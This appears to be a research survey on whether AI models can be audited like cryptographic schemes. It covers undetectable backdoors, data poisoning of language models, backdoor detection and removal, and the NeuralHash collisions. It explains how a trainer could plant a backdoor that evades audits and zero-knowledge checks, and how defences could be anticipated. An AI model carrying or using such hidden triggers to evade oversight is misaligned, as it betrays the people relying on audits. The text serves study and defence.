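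Hash functions show that this requirement is flexible. SHA3-512 is a single function that its designers did not draw at random, but people trust it because years of attacks on an exactly stated problem have failed. Naor concedes that the classification of assumptions ignores such a history, but adds that the classification gives researchers a chance to create one. An insurer that retrains its model every month would need a new history of failed attacks for each version.

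Fairness, measured as a gap in approval rates, comes closer to meeting the requirement because commit-sample-prove tests it on cases drawn at random from the population. The statistical part of the resulting guarantee needs no hardness assumption.

### No parameter to increase

A designer who wants a stronger hash commitment can use a longer hash. Going from 256 to 512 bits adds little computation for honest users but raises the work of finding a collision from about $2^{128}$ evaluations to about $2^{256}$. Developers have no comparable setting for safety. A larger model takes more compute to train and run, and no known theorem implies that its misbehaviour becomes exponentially harder to trigger.

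In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) compare the resources of attackers and defenders for classifiers. They prove that every classification task allows at least one of the following: a defence that detects malicious inputs, a watermark based on secret test inputs, or an attack whose inputs look ordinary and fool every model the defender has the resources to train.

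As a rule of thumb, the theorem suggests that a defender who can run about $T^2$ steps of computation can build a defence against an attacker who can run $T$, if one exists under the theorem's assumptions. Stopping an attacker who can run $10^{12}$ steps might therefore take $10^{24}$. Some tasks may need much less, since the theorem gives a sufficient amount, not a minimum. Still, the honest party may need more computation than the attacker, whereas with a hash commitment the attacker needs more.

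### No exact test of success

Anyone can check a claimed collision by hashing the two files and comparing the results. A claim that a model is unsafe is harder to check, because someone has to decide whether a particular answer was unsafe, and reasonable people may disagree. Hidden behaviour is also hard to recognise. If the insurer's model denies most claims from one street, it may have learned about real fraud there, or the insurer may have put the residents on a secret blacklist.

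A developer can replace the vague property with an exact one, but the exact property may not be what the customer cares about. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on robustness certificates, give an example. These certificates guarantee that a model's answer will not change if someone alters the input by less than a distance $r$. A common method adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to the input many times and counts the answers. If the most common answer has a share $p_0$ and the runner-up a share $p_1$, then

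$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0) - \Phi^{-1}(p_1)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Suppose the insurer's model ignores the claim and answers "deny" 75% of the time and "approve" 25% of the time. The formula gives $r \approx 0.67\sigma$ for every customer, so every denial comes with a valid certificate, whether or not the denial is right. Cullen and colleagues point out that an input an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, so a certificate does not show that the input is clean.

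### When outsiders can take up the challenge

Apple's NeuralHash is a trained function that did have an exact test and, in effect, a public challenge. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its cloud storage against known images of child sexual abuse. A neural network would turn each photo into a 96-bit hash, and Apple had trained it to give the same hash to resized or recompressed copies of a photo.

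Within weeks, outsiders had extracted the network from Apple's software and published pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash. Researchers also found they could change a picture's hash without visibly changing the picture. Apple responded that the extracted network was not the final version and that a second, secret check on its servers would catch false matches. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

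Finding a collision in an ideal 96-bit hash function would take about $2^{48}$ evaluations, and matching one given hash would take about $2^{96}$. NeuralHash fell far short of this because it had to give similar pictures similar hashes, whereas a cryptographic hash must hide any similarity between inputs. In SHA-3, a tiny change to the input produces an unrelated output, so attackers can't tell whether they are getting closer to a collision. NeuralHash's output changes gradually as the picture changes, which can guide an attacker even if the hash is made longer.

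The insurer could publish a similar challenge by offering a reward for any input on which its model misbehaves. Finding one would disprove the claim that the model has no hidden behaviour. But Naor also requires that if an assumption is false, someone can solve the challenge in a reasonable time. Even if the insurer's claim is false, the reward could go unclaimed forever, because the people who planted the behaviour may be the only ones who could find the input.

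### One input in a billion

Suppose the model misbehaves on one input in a billion, and an auditor tests 10,000 random inputs. The probability that the auditor meets at least one bad input is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00001,$$

or about 1 in 100,000. Someone who knows the trigger can produce it at will.

The auditor's chance of finding misbehaviour grows at most in proportion to the number of inputs tested. With a million inputs, the chance is 0.1%, and raising it to 95% would take about three billion. An auditor who finds no misbehaviour in 10,000 tests can be 95% confident only that the rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.03%. If an insurer decides a million claims a year, that result still allows for misbehaviour on almost 300 of them.

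Naor's factoring challenge has the same problem. If a tiny fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the possible numbers were easy to factor, the assumption would be false, but a single random challenge would almost certainly miss the easy ones. Naor therefore uses a short challenge that covers roughly $1/\varepsilon$ numbers at once, and the solver needs to factor only one of them. This works because the solver searches for an easy number and the challenger only checks the factors. The insurer's auditor could also leave the search to others, but they would find the trigger only if a feasible search could reach it.

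### Backdoors that no feasible search can find

Hardness assumptions apply to trained models, but they can help a dishonest trainer. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will detect. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company could then sell applicants advice on which insignificant details to change so that the model approves their loans.

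A backdoor in their sense comes with a secret key, and whoever holds the key can slightly alter any input to change the model's answer. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no feasible detector can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. The theorems differ in what the detector can access.

| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those from any training procedure | Those from two specific methods: random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons |
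| What the detector gets | Answers to queries of its choice | The complete model, the training data and the random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist, which is enough for digital signatures | Certain lattice problems are hard (Fourier features), or finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard (ReLU) |
| Can others copy a trigger? | No, seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones | Yes, anyone who sees one triggered input can trigger the backdoor on others |
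| Main limit | Someone who reads the weights may notice the backdoor | The proofs do not cover networks that the trainer goes on to optimise in the usual way |

Under the black-box guarantee, even someone with the full description of the backdoored model can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original, although they may notice that the model contains something suspicious. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both impossible to copy and invisible to someone with the weights.

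These theorems are reductions like those cryptographers use to defend their schemes. Anyone who could detect the backdoor could also forge signatures or solve the underlying problem, so if the hardness assumption holds, whoever planted the backdoor is safe from detection.

The insurer could plant such a backdoor before it commits to its model. The model would still pass commit-sample-prove, because fresh random claims would almost never contain a trigger. When a favoured customer later submitted a triggered claim, the insurer could truthfully prove in zero knowledge that the audited model had approved it.

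A proof of training may not help either. In the white-box constructions, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so the proof would also have to show that the randomness was genuine. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the randomness, or that several servers could generate it jointly, provided at least one is honest. They add that this works only when the client specifies the whole training procedure. A client who hires a company for its expertise can't check the procedure in the same way.

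Further training by the client may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers. Gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change the converted network.

### An attacker who controls only the data

These results assume that the attacker controls the training or the weights. An outsider who can only add bad examples to the insurer's training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that backdoors planted only through the labels of training examples can't have this kind of cryptographic protection.

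To plant the backdoor, the training procedure must use labelled examples to teach the model the trigger rule. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 trigger examples and two kinds of secret rule about lists of numbers. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the list, the attacked models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. The other rule mixed all the positions using secret weights, which is related to a lattice problem. Both sets of models did no better than chance on new inputs under this rule, even though the attacked models had memorised many of their training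 examples.

The defender does need representative examples of triggers, which may be hard to get. In another experiment, the trigger was a combination of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. Kaneko used an existing search method to find likely triggers and labelled them by watching how the backdoored model behaved. This worked well for combinations of up to eight strings, though it needed some extra examples, but it usually failed for ten.

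Kaneko's theorem is therefore useful to an insurer that worries about poisoned data. It does not protect customers from the insurer, which can edit the weights directly or choose the randomness.

### Catching a trigger when it arrives

A defender that can recognise the trigger when it arrives may not need to find it in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) model this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

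1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model.
2. The challenger draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

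The result depends on the *VC dimension* $d$ of the class of models, which is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. At best, a defender with unlimited computing power loses with probability proportional to $d\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. This probability is capped at 50%, which the defender can achieve by guessing. For $d = 1{,}000$ and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, it is roughly one in a million. Large neural networks have a much larger VC dimension, so the guarantee is much weaker for them.

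A defender with realistic computing power can still win for any class of models that can be learned efficiently from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for the class of all programs of reasonable size, because the attacker can disguise the program so well that the defender learns nothing useful from its code.

The trigger in step 2 must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could easily insert a backdoor that the defender would miss. The game therefore doesn't cover an insurer that chooses which claims to favour, even if its model belongs to a class that is easy to learn.

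### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The idea behind these methods comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45, a user picks a random number, say 80, and asks the program for $37 + 80$ and $45 - 80$. The correct answers are 17 and 65. The user then asks the program to add these, and the correct result, 82, is also the sum of 37 and 45. The chance that all three answers are correct is at least 55%, so if the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly right. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to $37 + 45$ gains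 nothing, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this to models whose correct answers have a known structure. Their definition of security requires the corrected model to be essentially the same as one the defender could have produced independently of the attacker. The definition makes no assumption about how the attacker built the original model. The defender only needs to check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a few random examples.

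They give such methods for correct answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of functions that includes small decision trees. For linear functions, the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, and the defender needs no new labelled examples. The basic method multiplies the permitted error by 20 times the number of variables. Suppose the insurer's payouts depend almost linearly on 50 variables, evenly spread over the permitted range, and its model is accurate to within \$1 on nearly all claims. The corrected payout is then almost certainly within \$1,000 of a benign reference value on every claim, including triggered ones. A refined method reduces this loss of accuracy if the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

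The correction relies on an assumption about the structure of the correct answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if those answers could follow any pattern, removing a backdoor takes about as much data as training a new model. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for a language model's correct answers. Someone other than the insurer would also have to run the correction, or the insurer would have to prove that it used genuine randomness.

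The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proposed a simpler remedy: averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input. This works only if the changes are larger than those that activate the backdoor. A trainer who knows the defender's settings can plan for them, for instance by corrupting the answers to all nearby inputs as well.

#### Is removal easier than detection?

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare the two approaches using a formal game in which a trainer produces a model, an attacker sends it inputs designed to cause errors, and a defender responds. *Detection* succeeds if the defender raises an alarm whenever the model's answers are wrong. *Mitigation* succeeds if the defender either raises an alarm or returns correct answers of its own. In both cases, the defender must not raise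 alarms about ordinary inputs.

For classification, they prove that a defender can detect errors exactly when it can produce correct answers. A defender that can detect errors can return the model's answers whenever there is no alarm. A defender that can produce correct answers can compare them with the model's and raise an alarm if many differ. This works because each input has only one right answer.

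The second half of this argument fails for generative tasks. Two good letters to the same customer will usually differ, so the defender learns nothing from a difference between the model's letter and their own. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which the defender can mitigate but not detect. If the trainer used $K$ examples, the defender can mitigate with on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ fresh ones, or roughly 1,000 for a model trained on a million. Detection fails even if the defender has many more examples than the trainer. The proof assumes several advanced forms of encryption, signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, and the task is artificial.

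The result supports the search for methods that correct a language model's answers without first deciding whether an input is malicious. But Gluch and Goldwasser assume that the trainer is honest and only the inputs are malicious. They note that if the trainer is the attacker, detection and mitigation may not be equivalent even for classification, so the insurer's customers can't use the theorem to decide which of the two to ask for.
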